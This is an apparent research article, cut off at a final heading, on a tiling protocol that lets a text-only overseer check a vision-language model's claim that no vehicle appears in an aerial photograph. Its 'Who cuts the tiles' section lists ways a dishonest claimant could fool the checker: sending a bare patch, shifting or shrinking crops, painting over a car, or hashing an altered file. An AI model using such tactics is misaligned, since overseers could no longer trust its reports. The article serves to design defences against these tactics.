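# Tile-by-tile scanning as a check on claims that nothing is present

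## Claims of absence and the overseer who cannot see the input

Tile-by-tile scanning is a way to check an AI system's report that something does not appear in an image or recording. An operator cuts the input into small pieces, the system gives a verdict on each piece, and someone who can see the pieces checks some or all of the verdicts. It is for people and programs that must act on the report without seeing or hearing the input themselves. The method belongs to scalable oversight, the part of AI safety research that studies how a weaker or less informed supervisor can judge the work of a stronger AI system.

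Suppose a drone photograph of a car park is 8,000 pixels wide and 6,000 pixels high, and any vehicle in it would be between 20 and 64 pixels wide. A vision-language model, which takes in pictures and text and answers in text, is given the photograph and answers "there is no vehicle in this photograph". A second model, which can read only text, must accept or reject that claim, perhaps because a resurfacing crew is waiting to start. The vision-language model is the *claimant*, the text-only model is the *overseer*, and vehicles are the *target*, the kind of object the claim is about. The overseer can also call on a *checker*, which can be a person, a model or an object detector, to look at a piece of the photograph and confirm or correct what the claimant reported about it. The overseer has to ration the checker's time. If that time were unlimited, a reliable checker could examine every photograph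 in full and the claimant would be unnecessary.

The overseer could question the claimant directly, without a checker, an arrangement researchers call consultancy. Adhikari and Lapata (2025), in *Debating for Better Reasoning*, tested it with four small vision-language models and a text-only judge, on questions where the models had disagreed with one another. The judge read a model's description of the image, asked probing questions and then chose an answer. Depending on the model, the judge was right in 46.5% to 59.9% of cases, compared with 30.7% to 55.0% for the models alone, so questioning did help. But in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024), a consultant that could pick which answer to defend convinced the judge equally often whether it had picked the right answer or the wrong one. Debate, which adds a second model to argue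 the other side, did better in both studies. These experiments used models that are now old, and a sharper judge might ask sharper questions, but questioning the claimant still would not let the overseer see the car park.

An overseer that receives the image may still make little use of it. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) studies models that grade other models' answers about pictures. It reports that giving these judges the picture improved their accuracy by less than 3% on one benchmark and less than 5% on another. The judges could spot conflicts between an answer and an image, but they mostly graded on how informative the answer sounded.

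### What the model receives

A vision-language model divides an image into small squares and handles each square as one unit, called a *visual token*. Each square is 28 by 28 pixels in Claude models, according to *Vision*, Anthropic's guide to sending them images. OpenAI uses squares of 32 by 32 pixels, which it calls patches.

Both companies limit how many squares one image may fill. Recent Claude models accept at most 4,784 visual tokens and 2,576 pixels on the long side, and by default the service shrinks anything larger before the model receives it. This reduces the car park photograph to 2,212 by 1,659 pixels. Vohra and Xu (2026) point out in *Know When to Zoom* that a car 20 pixels wide in the original is then about 6 pixels wide. A car 64 pixels wide is reduced to about 18, still narrower than a single token. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI by default does not shrink an image of this size,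 but rejects it if it needs more than 30,000 patches. The photograph needs 250 × 188 = 47,000, so the request fails.

Shrinking the photograph measurably lowers accuracy on small details. It also means that "the photograph" can refer to either the operator's file or the smaller copy that the claimant received, so a claimant can report honestly on its copy and still be wrong about the file.

### One pointer for presence, none for absence

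Suppose the claimant had instead reported a vehicle and drawn a box around it. The overseer would pass the box to the checker, who would cut that patch out of the photograph and look at it. If the patch showed a car, that would confirm the claim, and nobody would need to check the rest of the photograph. A crop would work as well as a box, as would a timestamp for a sound in a recording.

Pointers can also refer to text. In some of the experiments by Kenton and colleagues, the judge could not see the article under discussion, so the debaters and consultants quoted from it. A tool verified that each quoted passage appeared in the article, which let the judge trust the quotation without trusting whoever supplied it.

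Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes* warns that when Claude points to something in an image, it gives the position in the shrunken copy. A corner at (553, 553) in the copy lies at (2,000, 2,000) in the 8,000 by 6,000 original. An overseer that skips the conversion will send the checker to the wrong patch of tarmac and reject a true claim. The checker can also misjudge what the patch shows. But both errors involve only one small patch, and a second look at it can correct them.

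Now go back to "there is no vehicle in this photograph". What could the claimant point to? The two claims have different logical forms:

- Presence: there is a place *x* in the photograph where a target lies, or ∃*x* T(*x*).
- Absence: at every place *x* in the photograph, no target lies, or ∀*x* ¬T(*x*).

One example is enough to prove that something is present, but proving that it is absent requires ruling out every place it could be. In the car park photograph, a square 20 pixels wide fits in 7,981 × 5,981 positions, or nearly 48 million. If the claimant points to a bare patch and the checker confirms that it is bare, the overseer has learned only about the positions inside that patch.

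The asymmetry also means that one confirmed car anywhere refutes a claim of absence. This matters most when the claimant is careless or dishonest. An invented vehicle can be exposed by checking the location the claimant has to give, but a report that overlooks or conceals a vehicle gives no location to check and looks exactly like a correct one. The claimant can add that it searched thoroughly, but the overseer can't check that any better than it could check the original claim.

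One look can support a claim of absence when it covers every place where the target could be. A close-up of a printed page that fills the frame leaves no room for a car, and a viewer takes in the whole page at once. Background knowledge can also limit the target to a few places. An aeroplane's engines are mounted in known positions, so a clear view of those positions is enough to show that an engine is missing. The car park is different because a vehicle could be almost anywhere in it.

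### Four meanings of "nothing"

So far "no vehicle" has passed for a single statement. An overseer who receives it may be hearing any of four:

- The claimant reported nothing: its output contains no box and mentions no vehicle.
- Nothing was visible: a careful viewer would find no vehicle in the photograph.
- Nothing was present: no vehicle stood in the car park when the drone passed over.
- The input could not settle the matter: the photograph supports neither a confident yes nor a confident no.

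An empty output doesn't always mean an empty scene, though people easily assume it does. In its example pictures, *What "Not" to Detect* (2025), a paper on detectors that must handle the word "not", treats a missing box as the model's finding that nothing in the image matches the description. That is a reasonable convention, but detectors also miss things that are present. In *MissingBench-Verified*, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026) ran the detector YOLOE on ordinary photographs, each containing a part that they had asked it to find. Even with a confidence threshold of 0.01, it found the part in only about 70% of them. A failed request also produces no boxes, so a program that counts boxes and ignores error messages would record zero vehicles for the car park photograph that OpenAI's service had refused to process.

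*VB* (Tripathi, 2026) is a benchmark about the difference between what is visible in a photograph and what is present. Each item pairs a photograph taken in or around a university campus with a yes/no question about what can be seen, such as whether a key blade is visible or a sign is readable. The model must choose one of three labels: VISIBLY_TRUE if a careful human would answer yes from the photograph with reasonable confidence, VISIBLY_FALSE if they would answer no, and ABSTAIN if the photograph supports neither answer. When something limits the view, the model also gives a reason code, with separate codes for an object hidden behind another, an object out of frame, and darkness, glare or distance.

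Under these rules, a blurred serial number gets VISIBLY_FALSE when the question is whether it is readable. The label is correct, but anyone who took it to mean "not there" would wrongly conclude that the object has no serial number.

The car park gives the same result. In each row below, the claimant could give the same sentence, "there is no vehicle in this photograph".

| The car park | Is a vehicle visible? | Was a vehicle present? | What a careful viewer can conclude |
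|---|---|---|---|
| A car stands under a dense tree | No | Yes | Nothing about the ground under the tree |
| A car stands in the open, blurred to a grey smear | Something is, but nobody can say what | Yes | Cannot tell |
| A car stands just beyond the left edge of the frame | No | Yes | Nothing about the ground outside the frame |
| There is no car, and the picture is sharp | No | No | No vehicle on the ground that the photograph shows |

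The hidden car shows a limit on how much VB's reason codes can help an overseer. VB's questions usually presuppose that an object exists ("the" key blade, "the" dog), and the photographer knew where it was. With a claim of absence, neither the object's existence nor its location is given. A tree with a car under it looks the same in the pixels as a tree without one, so a claimant can usefully report at most that the tree could conceal a vehicle. The blurred car is different because the viewer can point to a definite place and mark it as undecided. For the car beyond the edge, the sentence about "this photograph" is strictly true and becomes false only if the overseer reads it as a sentence about the car park.

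Davis, whose comments Tripathi acknowledges, had already listed these obstacles in *Unanswerable Questions About Images and Texts* (2020), which describes two replies that a good system should keep apart. If someone asks the colour of a horse and the picture has no horse, the system should deny the premise: "There's no horse in the picture." If the detail is too fine or out of sight, the system should reply that nobody can tell, or that it cannot tell but a more perceptive viewer might. Davis also describes VizWiz, a collection of 31,173 photographs and questions from blind and partially sighted people who had used an app to ask sighted helpers what was in front of them. These users are overseers in the full sense, because they cannot see the picture or judge whether it came out well enough to answer the question. Of their questions, 28% could not be answered from the photograph. An overseer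 that allowed its claimant only "present" or "absent" would force a definite answer in every such case.

VB partly measures how well models keep these meanings apart. Tripathi photographed each scene twice, making one physical change between the shots, such as stepping closer to a sign or moving an obstacle aside, so that a claim contradicted by the first photograph was true of the second. Among the scenes where a model had correctly rejected the claim for the first photograph, GPT-4o accepted it for the second in 80% of cases, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 66% and Claude Opus 4.5 in 57%. In the remaining cases, the model either still rejected the claim, though it was now true, or abstained. These are the benchmark's most relevant figures for an overseer worried about false reports of absence, though they come from 100 scenes in one neighbourhood and from models that have since had successors. VB's main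 scores don't measure whether models abstain when they should, because all 300 scored items have a definite answer. GPT-5 abstained on 78 of them and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 14, all unnecessarily.

Guo and colleagues found the opposite error, in which models report something that is absent. They took 118 photographs, erased one expected part from each, and asked ten models whether that part was clearly visible, visible but hard to see, or not visible. The models had recognised the part as visible at least 93% of the time in the unedited photographs, but they correctly answered "not visible" for only 44% to 75% of the edited ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which scored lowest, chose "hard to see" for 40% of the erased parts, so even a hedged answer about visibility can describe something that is not there. Letting three of the models crop and adjust the image raised their scores by no more than about five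 points. The set is small, and Guo and colleagues present it as evidence that the problem exists, not as a measure of how common it is. They attribute the errors to models answering from what such objects normally look like. If so, models could also wrongly report that an unexpected object, such as a car on a runway, is absent, but the experiment did not test that.

For the car park, the overseer should settle the wording of the claim before asking for a check. A checker can test "No vehicle is visible in the original file, at full size, to a careful viewer" by looking at the file. Whether the car park was empty also depends on what the trees may hide and what may lie outside the frame, so the overseer needs a map or a second photograph to check that.

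## How the tile protocol works and what it assumes

The tile protocol divides a photograph into rectangular tiles, each small enough for a checker to look at in full, and replaces the claim "no vehicle is visible in this photograph" with a separate claim about each tile. A claimant that overlooks or conceals a car must then give a wrong verdict on a particular tile, and anyone who checks that tile can find the error.

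The protocol has six steps:

1. The overseer states the target, with its smallest and largest size in the original file. Here that is any road vehicle between 20 and 64 pixels wide.
2. The overseer fixes the grid before the claimant answers.
3. A program cuts the tiles from the original file.
4. The claimant gives a verdict on every tile: target present (with its position), target absent, or cannot tell.
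5. A checker looks at some or all of the tiles and gives its own verdicts.
6. The overseer combines the tile verdicts into a verdict on the whole photograph.

Only the claimant and the checker need to see the image. The overseer can do the rest without looking at it, because a program can read the file as numbers.

### Preparing the tiles

Each tile must show a vehicle of the smallest size clearly enough to recognise. The largest size determines how far neighbouring tiles must overlap. The statement should also settle doubtful cases, such as whether a trailer counts as a vehicle, because otherwise the claimant and the checker could see the same thing and still disagree.

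To lay out the grid, the overseer needs only the photograph's dimensions. Suppose tiles are *t* pixels wide and neighbours share a strip of *v* pixels. Each further tile then adds *t* − *v* new pixels, so a photograph *W* pixels wide needs (*W* − *v*)/(*t* − *v*) columns, rounded up. The same formula with the height gives the rows. For the car park and 1,024-pixel tiles:

| Overlap | Columns | Rows | Tiles |
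|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8,000/1,024 = 7.8, so 8 | 6,000/1,024 = 5.9, so 6 | 48 |
| 64 pixels | 7,936/960 = 8.3, so 9 | 5,936/960 = 6.2, so 7 | 63 |

The overlap equals the width of the largest target, so a vehicle that crosses the edge of one tile lies whole in the next. In the 63-tile grid, the ninth column would start at pixel 7,680 and run 704 pixels past the edge of the photograph. The program can slide that column left to start at 6,976, and move the bottom row up similarly, so that all 63 tiles are the same size. Claude models accept each tile without shrinking it, and each uses 37 × 37 = 1,369 visual tokens. The whole scan takes about 86,000 visual tokens, about 18 times as many as the shrunken photograph.

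The overseer fixes the grid first because a claimant that drew it after studying the photograph could run a border through a car or leave a car in a gap between rectangles. A program can then confirm that the rectangles cover every pixel.

A program should also convert the positions the claimant reports. If the claimant marks a vehicle at (300, 940) in the tile in the third column and second row, the program adds the tile's corner, (1,920, 960), and gets (2,220, 1,900) in the photograph. Models that handle this themselves can make many errors. *Why VLMs Miss Small Objects, and When Zooming In Is Safe* (Shi, Gan and Jiang, 2026) reports such errors with architectural drawings. When the models chose their own zooms, only 64% of the points reported by Gemini 3.8 and 21% of those reported by Qwen3-VL lay within half a symbol's width of a real symbol. When a program cut the tiles and converted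 the positions, the figures were 95% and 70%.

A program cannot verify everything. According to *GeoRefer-Bench* (2026), a set of questions about aerial photographs, an automatic audit confirmed the outlines of objects and the exact rectangle of the source photograph that each of 700 scenes came from. The audit could not check whether a category name was the right word for a rooftop, so experts reviewed the names.

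### Collecting and checking the verdicts

The claimant should receive one tile per call. If it receives all 63 together and gives one answer, that answer may rest on only a few. *ASTERISM* (Cho, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested models on questions that nobody could answer from a single picture. For three open models, 75% to 85% of the wrong answers matched an answer the model had given when shown only one of the pictures, compared with 46% to 53% expected from wrong options drawn at random. Asking for every position doesn't remove the problem. When Shi and colleagues packed eight tiles into one call to GPT-5.6, the share of symbols it found fell from 77% to 47%, although each tile was as sharp as before.

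Each verdict needs a record, which could follow the pattern used by the remote-sensing system *RSure-Agent* (2026). Its tools return separate status codes for an empty result, insufficient data and a failed run. They must also return evidence such as the model, the thresholds and the input resolution, and a result that lacks a required field fails verification even if its status is "ok". For the car park, a record could hold the tile's coordinates, a fingerprint of its pixels, the verdict and the name of whoever gave it. If only 62 records arrive, the scan is incomplete, even if the verdict in all 62 is "absent".

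The permitted verdicts have to include "cannot tell", though the overseer can't rely on a model to use it. Vohra and Xu offered models this option in questions about small details. When a model answered correctly with tiles but not with the whole photograph, the detail had probably been too small to see in the whole photograph. Claude and Gemini models had answered "cannot tell" in about half of these cases. Gemini's other answers in these cases were all confident and wrong.

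The checker should judge a tile before it learns the claimant's verdict. In an example from *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, a model was grading two answers, and the more informative one misled it about a name. When asked the same question directly, the model correctly replied that nobody could determine the name from the picture. A checker that first reads "absent: dry tarmac, two painted arrows, no vehicles" may grade the description instead of the tile.

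### Five premises

Suppose all 63 verdicts are "absent". The overseer needs five premises to conclude that no vehicle is visible in the photograph:

- *Visibility*: any target in a tile is large and clear enough for whoever judges the tile to make out.
- *Containment*: every target in the photograph lies whole inside at least one tile.
- *Locality*: one tile is enough to recognise the target.
- *Reliability*: whoever judges a tile reports a target that they can make out and recognise there.
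- *Authenticity*: the picture they judged is the stated rectangle of the stated file.

The conclusion follows from these premises by contradiction. If the photograph contained a vehicle, some tile would hold all of it (containment) and someone would have judged that tile (authenticity). That person could have made out the vehicle and recognised it (visibility and locality), and so would have reported it (reliability). But every verdict was "absent", so there is no vehicle. If any one premise fails, a vehicle can be missed even when the other four hold.

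The protocol assumes that the model judging a tile can see any target object in it. This assumption fails for a grey car 20 pixels wide on grey tarmac. The car covers less than one visual token, and the model can't distinguish it from a stain, although the car would be visible if the tile were enlarged.

Containment can fail in the grid without overlap. If a van 64 pixels wide is centred on the border at pixel 1,024, each tile shows only 32 pixels of it, and a judge may mistake each half for a kerb or a skip.

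Locality holds for ordinary vehicles but can fail if the overseer changes the target to "a vehicle in a bay reserved for ambulances". The car may be clearly visible in the middle of a tile while the sign that reserves the bay is 1,500 pixels away, so a judge who sees only the car's tile cannot know that the car is a target.

The protocol assumes that the judge is reliable, and this assumption fails when the judge overlooks a white car in the open after fifty empty tiles. A judge can also wrongly conclude that a missing object is present. Guo and colleagues describe a model searching a photograph for an aeroplane's horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, which they had erased. The model cropped the right area, and the crop clearly showed that the stabiliser was missing, but the model concluded that its crop had cut the part off.

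Authenticity fails if a faulty program sends the judge one empty tile twice and never sends the neighbouring tile, which contains a car. Every verdict is then correct about the picture the judge received.

The overseer can examine visibility, containment and locality before receiving any verdicts, because these assumptions depend on the target and the grid. Reliability has to be measured, and authenticity depends on who handles the file.

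### Who cuts the tiles

If the overseer holds the file, its own program should cut the tiles and send them to the claimant and the checker. A problem arises when the file is on the claimant's server and the checker has to work from crops the claimant supplies.

Such a claimant could send a bare patch from elsewhere in the photograph, or from last week's photograph of the same car park. It could also shift the crop by 60 pixels so that a car at the edge drops out, shrink the crop until the car is unrecognisable, or paint tarmac over the car. An honest claimant that fails to convert its coordinates will also send the wrong patch.

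The checker may not notice that it has been given the wrong image. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) counts it as a separate kind of failure when a model answers from an unrelated picture without mentioning that it is unrelated. In the car park, even a careful person would see nothing wrong, since one patch of tarmac looks much like another.

A cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that a program calculates from a file's bytes, can help the overseer check a file. The same bytes always give the same hash, and with a sound method nobody has a practical way to construct a different file that matches it. If the drone's operator sends the overseer the photograph's hash before the claimant receives the file, the overseer can later confirm that a file is identical to the original photograph. A hash that the claimant calculates from its own crop is much less useful, because it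 shows only that the crop has not changed since the hash was calculated.

To check that a crop came from the photograph, a trusted program can cut the same rectangle from the original and compare the two. It should compare pixel values rather than files, because two JPEG copies of one rectangle can look identical and still have different hashes. Vohra and Xu, for example, saved their tiles as JPEG files at quality 95 and used lower settings when a file was too large.

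If the overseer can't obtain the file, the operator can build a hash tree. A program hashes each tile together with its row and column, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash, the root, remains. The overseer stores only the root. For a grid of 63 tiles, the overseer can recalculate the root from a tile, its position, and six other hashes. If the tile has altered pixels or the wrong position, the result will not match the stored root.

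Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Revision-Bound Evidence Cuts*, built a scheme of this kind for photographs of 48 museum objects. The issuer signs a statement that includes the hash of the original file, the version of the software that decoded it and the root of the tree. The verifier must choose the region before the proof arrives and may not take that choice from the sender's packet. The program accepted all 576 genuine extractions and rejected all 5,184 packets that Alpay and Alpay had altered, for example by changing a pixel, a coordinate or the name of the source. It also rejected 864 substitutions, including valid proofs for a different photograph. Alpay and Alpay designed these attacks themselves, so the results show that the program enforces its rules, but not that it would stop a determined attacker.

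It matters who builds the tree, because a claimant could paint over the car, build the tree from the altered photograph and sign it, and every proof would pass. Even an honestly built tree can't verify anything that happened before someone hashed the file, such as whether the drone took the picture today or flew over the right car park. Alpay and Alpay state that their proofs do not establish how an image was captured.

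A hash also doesn't show that the checker looked at the tile. *MIRAGE* (2026) reports that vision-language models describe pictures they never received, and that these descriptions are not noticeably different from their descriptions of real ones. The checker could therefore report "absent" for a tile that failed to upload. An overseer that makes the calls itself can check the usage records for missing pictures. Vohra and Xu could predict from an image's size how many tokens a service would report, so 63 tiles of the same size should produce equal counts, and a missing picture would stand out. The program could also print a random code in a margin beside each tile and ask the checker to copy it into the verdict. A correct code would show that the picture arrived, though not that the checker searched it.

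### Internal tiling, detection lists and "I checked everywhere"

Many vision-language models also cut pictures into tiles, which is easy to confuse with the protocol. *Text-Guided Semantic Image Encoder* (Thirukovalluru, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual design. The model splits an image into tiles of, for example, 448 by 448 pixels, and an encoder turns each tile separately into 256 visual tokens. The model then joins the tokens from all the tiles into one sequence and writes one answer. It doesn't give a verdict for each tile, so a checker can't compare its own tile verdicts with the model's.

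Internal tiling doesn't guarantee full resolution either. InternVL, a family of open models, uses at most 12 such tiles and arranges them mainly by the shape of the image, according to *Not All Error Yields to Scale* (2026). The car park photograph has a 4:3 aspect ratio, so it is resized to 1,792 by 1,344 pixels and split into a grid of four tiles by three. A car 20 pixels wide in the original becomes less than 5 pixels wide.

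Software for finding small objects comes closer. SAHI's *How Sliced Inference Works* explains how the tool cuts a large photograph into overlapping slices, runs a detector on each and merges the results, by default adding a pass over the whole image. Its output is one list of boxes for the whole photograph. A slice with no boxes adds nothing to the list, so an overseer can't tell whether the detector searched it or skipped it. Logging every slice would fix this, but the log would still need a way to record "cannot tell".

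A language model writing the list may also stop early. Shi and colleagues cite earlier work showing that detectors that write out objects one after another tend to stop before they have listed them all. *The Perceptual Bandwidth Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models* (2026) instructs its image-searching agent never to conclude that an object is missing solely because a tool returned nothing. Unlike that agent, a blind overseer can't look at the picture again, so it needs an explicit verdict for each tile.

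The statement "I checked all 63 tiles" can be checked only if there are 63 records, one for each tile, each from a call that contained that tile. Without those records, it is no easier to check than "I checked everywhere" or the original claim that nothing is present.

### What researchers have tested

There appears to be no published test of the whole protocol with an overseer who lacks the input, although the search covered research preprints and not blogs or forums. Researchers have tested most of the parts separately.

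Shi and colleagues tested fixed tiles and converted positions on thousands of images, but they scored the models against known answers and had no overseer. Vohra and Xu found that giving Claude and Gemini models up to nine tiles raised their accuracy by 11.1 to 14.5 percentage points. They sent the tiles together and asked for one answer, so their result supports using closer views but doesn't measure verdicts on individual tiles. *SIEVES* (2026) has a model judge from a crop alone whether it supports an answer. This resembles the checker's job for a claim that something is present, where a single crop can be enough.

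*PROVE* (2026) tested a rule for combining evidence of absence. Its model searches an image for the object that a phrase describes and scores the object as absent when even the strongest evidence from any patch is weak. This rule separated present from absent objects about as well as the alternatives tested, or better. But the patches are internal to one model, and nobody checks them individually.

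Experiments with an overseer who doesn't have the picture have used debate instead of tiles. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes early work by Irving and colleagues (2018), in which debaters revealed information about an image to a judge with limited abilities, who then classified the image more accurately. Adhikari and Lapata's experiment with a text-only judge is the closest to the car park case. After a debate, the judge was right on 58.6% to 60.5% of the disputed questions, depending on the model. It worked from the debaters' descriptions and arguments, and could not send a piece of the picture to someone who could look at it.

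## Targets too small to see and tiles too crowded to search

The visibility premise is that whoever judges a tile can make out any target in it. This depends largely on how many visual tokens the target covers, so an overseer can estimate whether the premise is true without looking at the photograph.

### Target scale

*Target scale*, written *S*, is the width of a target in the image the model receives, counted in visual tokens:

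*S* = *m* · *s* / *t*

Here *m* is the target's width in pixels in the original file. The scaling factor *s* is the number of pixels the model receives for each original pixel along one side, after any resizing by the operator or the service. The width of a visual token in pixels is *t*.

If the operator sends a tile at full size to an OpenAI model with 32-pixel tokens, a vehicle 20 pixels wide has a target scale of 20 × 1/32 = 0.63, so it spans less than two-thirds of one token. A vehicle 64 pixels wide has a target scale of 2. In the shrunken photograph that Claude models receive, *s* is 2,212/8,000 = 0.28 and tokens are 28 pixels wide, so the target scale is 0.20 for the small vehicle and 0.63 for the large one.

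Shi and colleagues used artificial images to measure how large *S* needs to be, as part of a study with about 187,000 requests to 12 models. Each image held eight copies of a symbol from an architectural drawing and eight look-alikes, on a white background crossed by thin grey lines. The model received a picture of the symbol and had to list the position of every copy. Recall, the share of copies found, rose gradually as the symbols got larger. The best models found half the copies at an *S* below 0.3, while Gemini 2.5 Flash needed 1.28.

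Gemini 3.8 allowed a cleaner test because its users can change the number of tokens per image without changing the pixels. With symbols 8 pixels wide, it found 44% of the copies at about 257 tokens, 54% at 1,090 and 71% at 2,210.

Shi and colleagues recommend an *S* of at least 1.5, which is above the value at which each model they tested found half the targets. Finding half is too low a standard for a claim of absence, so they also report the *S* at which a model finds 90% of the targets and at least 90% of its reports are correct. That was 0.57 for GPT-6.1, 0.63 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 0.29 for Gemini 4. Qwen3-VL, an open model, did not meet this standard even at 2.8. For the newer models, 1.5 leaves a wide margin on black symbols against white. A grey car on grey tarmac has much less contrast, so an overseer who wants to use a smaller value should first test it on pictures of real vehicles.

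To raise the 20-pixel vehicle from 0.63 to 1.5, a program must enlarge the tile 2.4 times, from 1,024 to 2,458 pixels wide. The program calculates every new pixel from the old ones, so enlarging adds no detail, but it spreads the existing detail over more tokens. Whether that helps depends on the model. When Shi and colleagues doubled the size of images with 8-pixel symbols, GPT-5.6's recall rose from 65% to 83%, while Claude Sonnet 5.5's stayed about the same.

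Enlarging an image can't restore detail that an earlier resizing removed. Another experiment compared crops cut from the original image with crops cut from a copy reduced fourfold, all shown at the same size. Recall on crops from the reduced copy was lower for all eight models, by 19 to 58 percentage points. This is why the protocol cuts tiles from the original file. A tile cut from the 2,212-pixel copy and enlarged would have the right *S*, but the car in it would still have only six pixels' worth of detail across its width.

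### Small print in large photographs

Vohra and Xu measured how much detail survives when a service resizes an image. They tested two models each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and one open model, Qwen3.8-27B.

Their first test resembles an optician's letter chart. Each image shows a random five-character code on a small white label against a plain grey background. A thick red ring surrounds the label, so the model only has to read the code, not find it. The letters are between 4 and 128 pixels tall, and the largest of the four backgrounds is 8,000 by 6,000 pixels, the size of the car park photograph. The table gives the letter height at which each model, at default settings, read half the codes without error. The last column is a prediction for an 8K photograph, based on the same results.

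| Model | 1,024 × 768 background | 8,000 × 6,000 background | 7,680 × 4,320 photograph (predicted) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 4.2 pixels | 12.0 | 11 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 4.7 | 14.4 | 13 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 4.2 | 13.2 | 13 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.8 | 13.7 | 13 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 4.3 | rejected | rejected |
| GPT-6 Luna | 4 to 6 | rejected | rejected |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 5.4 | 15.1 | 10 |

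OpenAI's "high" setting shrinks large images instead of rejecting them. At that setting, the two OpenAI models would be able to read letters in the 8K photograph only if they were at least 14 to 16 pixels tall. The figure for Qwen is uncertain, because the smallest letters it could read got larger even on backgrounds that its service hadn't shrunk.

Claude's limits allowed a direct check on whether shrinking causes the loss. The current limit keeps 1.74 times as many pixels per side as the limit for older Claude models. If shrinking fully explained the loss, letters would have to be 1.74 times as tall under the old limit. The ratio was 1.73 for Haiku and 1.78 for Sonnet on the largest background, but about 1.55 for both on the next largest, so the explanation fits well but not exactly.

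The token count is a less reliable guide for Gemini. Gemini 3.8 Flash could read letters 0.15 of a token tall on the smallest background and only 0.06 of a token tall on the largest, so a token from a large image must carry more detail. Vohra and Xu found that Flash behaves as if its default setting shrank every large image to about 2,300 to 2,600 pixels on the long side. If so, a 20-pixel car in the car park photograph would be about six pixels wide when it reached Gemini, much as it is for Claude.

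These letter heights are too optimistic for a search, because the target in a search isn't marked with a red ring. Vohra and Xu had a related problem with a program they wrote to decide, before each call, whether a photograph needed tiling. The program tiled a photograph only if a detail 16 pixels tall would become unreadable. With Claude and Gemini, it sent at least 96% of real photographs whole, and the models scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower than with tiles. In one of the question sets, the median target was 36 pixels across its shorter side, and tiles still raised accuracy by 8 to 18 points. A model may need far more than the minimum number of pixels to answer a question about an object in a busy scene.

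### Answers about details that were there

The real photographs came with 601 multiple-choice questions about small details in street scenes, satellite images, surveillance footage and other large pictures. Each question had a "cannot tell" option. Vohra and Xu sent each photograph whole, then again as an overview with four or nine overlapping tiles.

With up to nine tiles, Claude Sonnet 5.5's accuracy rose from 72.4% to 83.5%, Haiku's from 59.2% to 73.7% and Gemini 3.8 Flash's from 68.1% to 80.5%. On the satellite and aerial images, which are closest to the car park, Sonnet's rose from 60.0% to 80.8%. GPT-6.1 Sol's rose from 50.7% to 83.7%, mainly because OpenAI's default had rejected 215 of the whole photographs. On the whole photographs that were accepted, Sol had answered 79.0% of the questions correctly.

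Tiles also helped with the 304 photographs that Claude received at full size, adding 5.3 points for Sonnet and 12.2 for Haiku, so shrinking doesn't explain all of the improvement. Vohra and Xu believe that an object is easier for the model to use when it fills more of the picture.

On questions that a model got right only with tiles, the two Gemini models had stated a confidence of at least 70 out of 100 in their wrong answers about the whole photograph in 43% and 48% of cases, compared with 5% and 9% for the Claude models. Claude's stated confidence was therefore a useful guide to when to tile. Tiling a photograph only after an unsure reply scored within 1.4 points of tiling every photograph.

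Relying on the same trigger for claims of absence would be risky. All 601 questions concern things that are in the photograph. A model that is asked for the colour of a car and can't find one can infer from the question that it has probably missed something. But if it is asked whether there is any car, it would also find none in an empty car park, so it has no particular reason to answer "cannot tell". Claude might then report "absent" with full confidence. The experiment didn't test this, so its error rates are only indirect evidence about claims of absence. The listing task that Shi and colleagues used is closer to a test of such claims, because a model that overlooks every copy of a symbol returns an empty list.

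### Tiles that shrink the picture, and pixels that do harm

Tiling is meant to show the target larger than it appeared in the whole image. It is unlikely to make the target smaller in the car park photograph, because the services reduce the whole photograph so much. With smaller pictures, a tiling program can shrink the target without anyone noticing.

Shi and colleagues tested a recipe that resizes every drawing until its symbols are 44 pixels wide and then cuts it into 1,024-pixel tiles. On large drawings, this enlarged the symbols in the models' input. But on a drawing of only 2,489 by 1,301 pixels, with symbols 142 pixels wide, it lowered *S* from 2.86 to 1.40. GPT-5.4 found every symbol in that drawing when it was whole, but only 75% of them in the tiles. The recipe shrank some images in 21 combinations of a model and a data set, and average recall on those images fell in 19 combinations,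 by as much as 28 percentage points. The two exceptions were GPT-6.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 on the architectural drawings, where both found nearly every symbol with or without the recipe.

Such a recipe would also fail in the car park, because the vehicles differ in size. If the program resized the photograph until a 64-pixel vehicle was 44 pixels wide, a 20-pixel vehicle would be less than 14 pixels wide, with an *S* of 0.43. The scale therefore has to suit the smallest target. A program can calculate *S* for the whole photograph and for a tile, and not send any tile whose *S* is lower than the photograph's. Shi and colleagues consider models that never do worse with more tokens or less content. They prove that such a model finds on average at least as many targets in tiles as in the whole image, though not necessarily all of them, provided the tiles overlap by one target and don't shrink the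 picture.

Models sometimes get worse with more pixels. When Shi and colleagues sent 14 large drawings to GPT-5.6 at their original size instead of 1,600 pixels wide, its F1 score, which combines recall with the share of reports that are correct, fell from 0.89 to 0.33. GPT-5.4's recall fell by 60 percentage points on artificial images that the researchers enlarged to 2,048 pixels and OpenAI's service then shrank. All four cases of worse performance with more pixels in the researchers' data involved OpenAI models and images larger than their standard input.

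At full size, GPT-5.6 often reported about the right number of symbols but put them in the wrong places. These errors would affect a claim of absence less than the scores suggest, because a misplaced report still stops a tile from counting as empty. But they would send the checker to a patch of tarmac with no symbol on it.

In *Can't Find Waldo*, Schild and de Melo (2026) found similar harm in older models, including Llama 3.2 and several versions of Qwen. They took 1,000 questions about pictures and either enlarged each picture or placed it on a larger white canvas, leaving its content unchanged. Some models improved when the picture was 1.5 times as large but declined at larger sizes, while others declined with any enlargement. White margins that extended both the width and the height lowered accuracy by at most 10%. Margins that extended only one of them added fewer tokens but lowered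 accuracy by 5% to 18%, and Schild and de Melo attribute this larger drop to the unusual shape of the resulting image. The car park grid avoids such shapes by sliding its last column inwards. Cutting that column off at the photograph's edge would have left strips 320 pixels wide and 1,024 pixels tall.

Shi and colleagues recommend quickly testing any new way of sending images by sending a few regions that contain known targets, each at two sizes, and checking that the larger size does no worse.

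### Crowded calls

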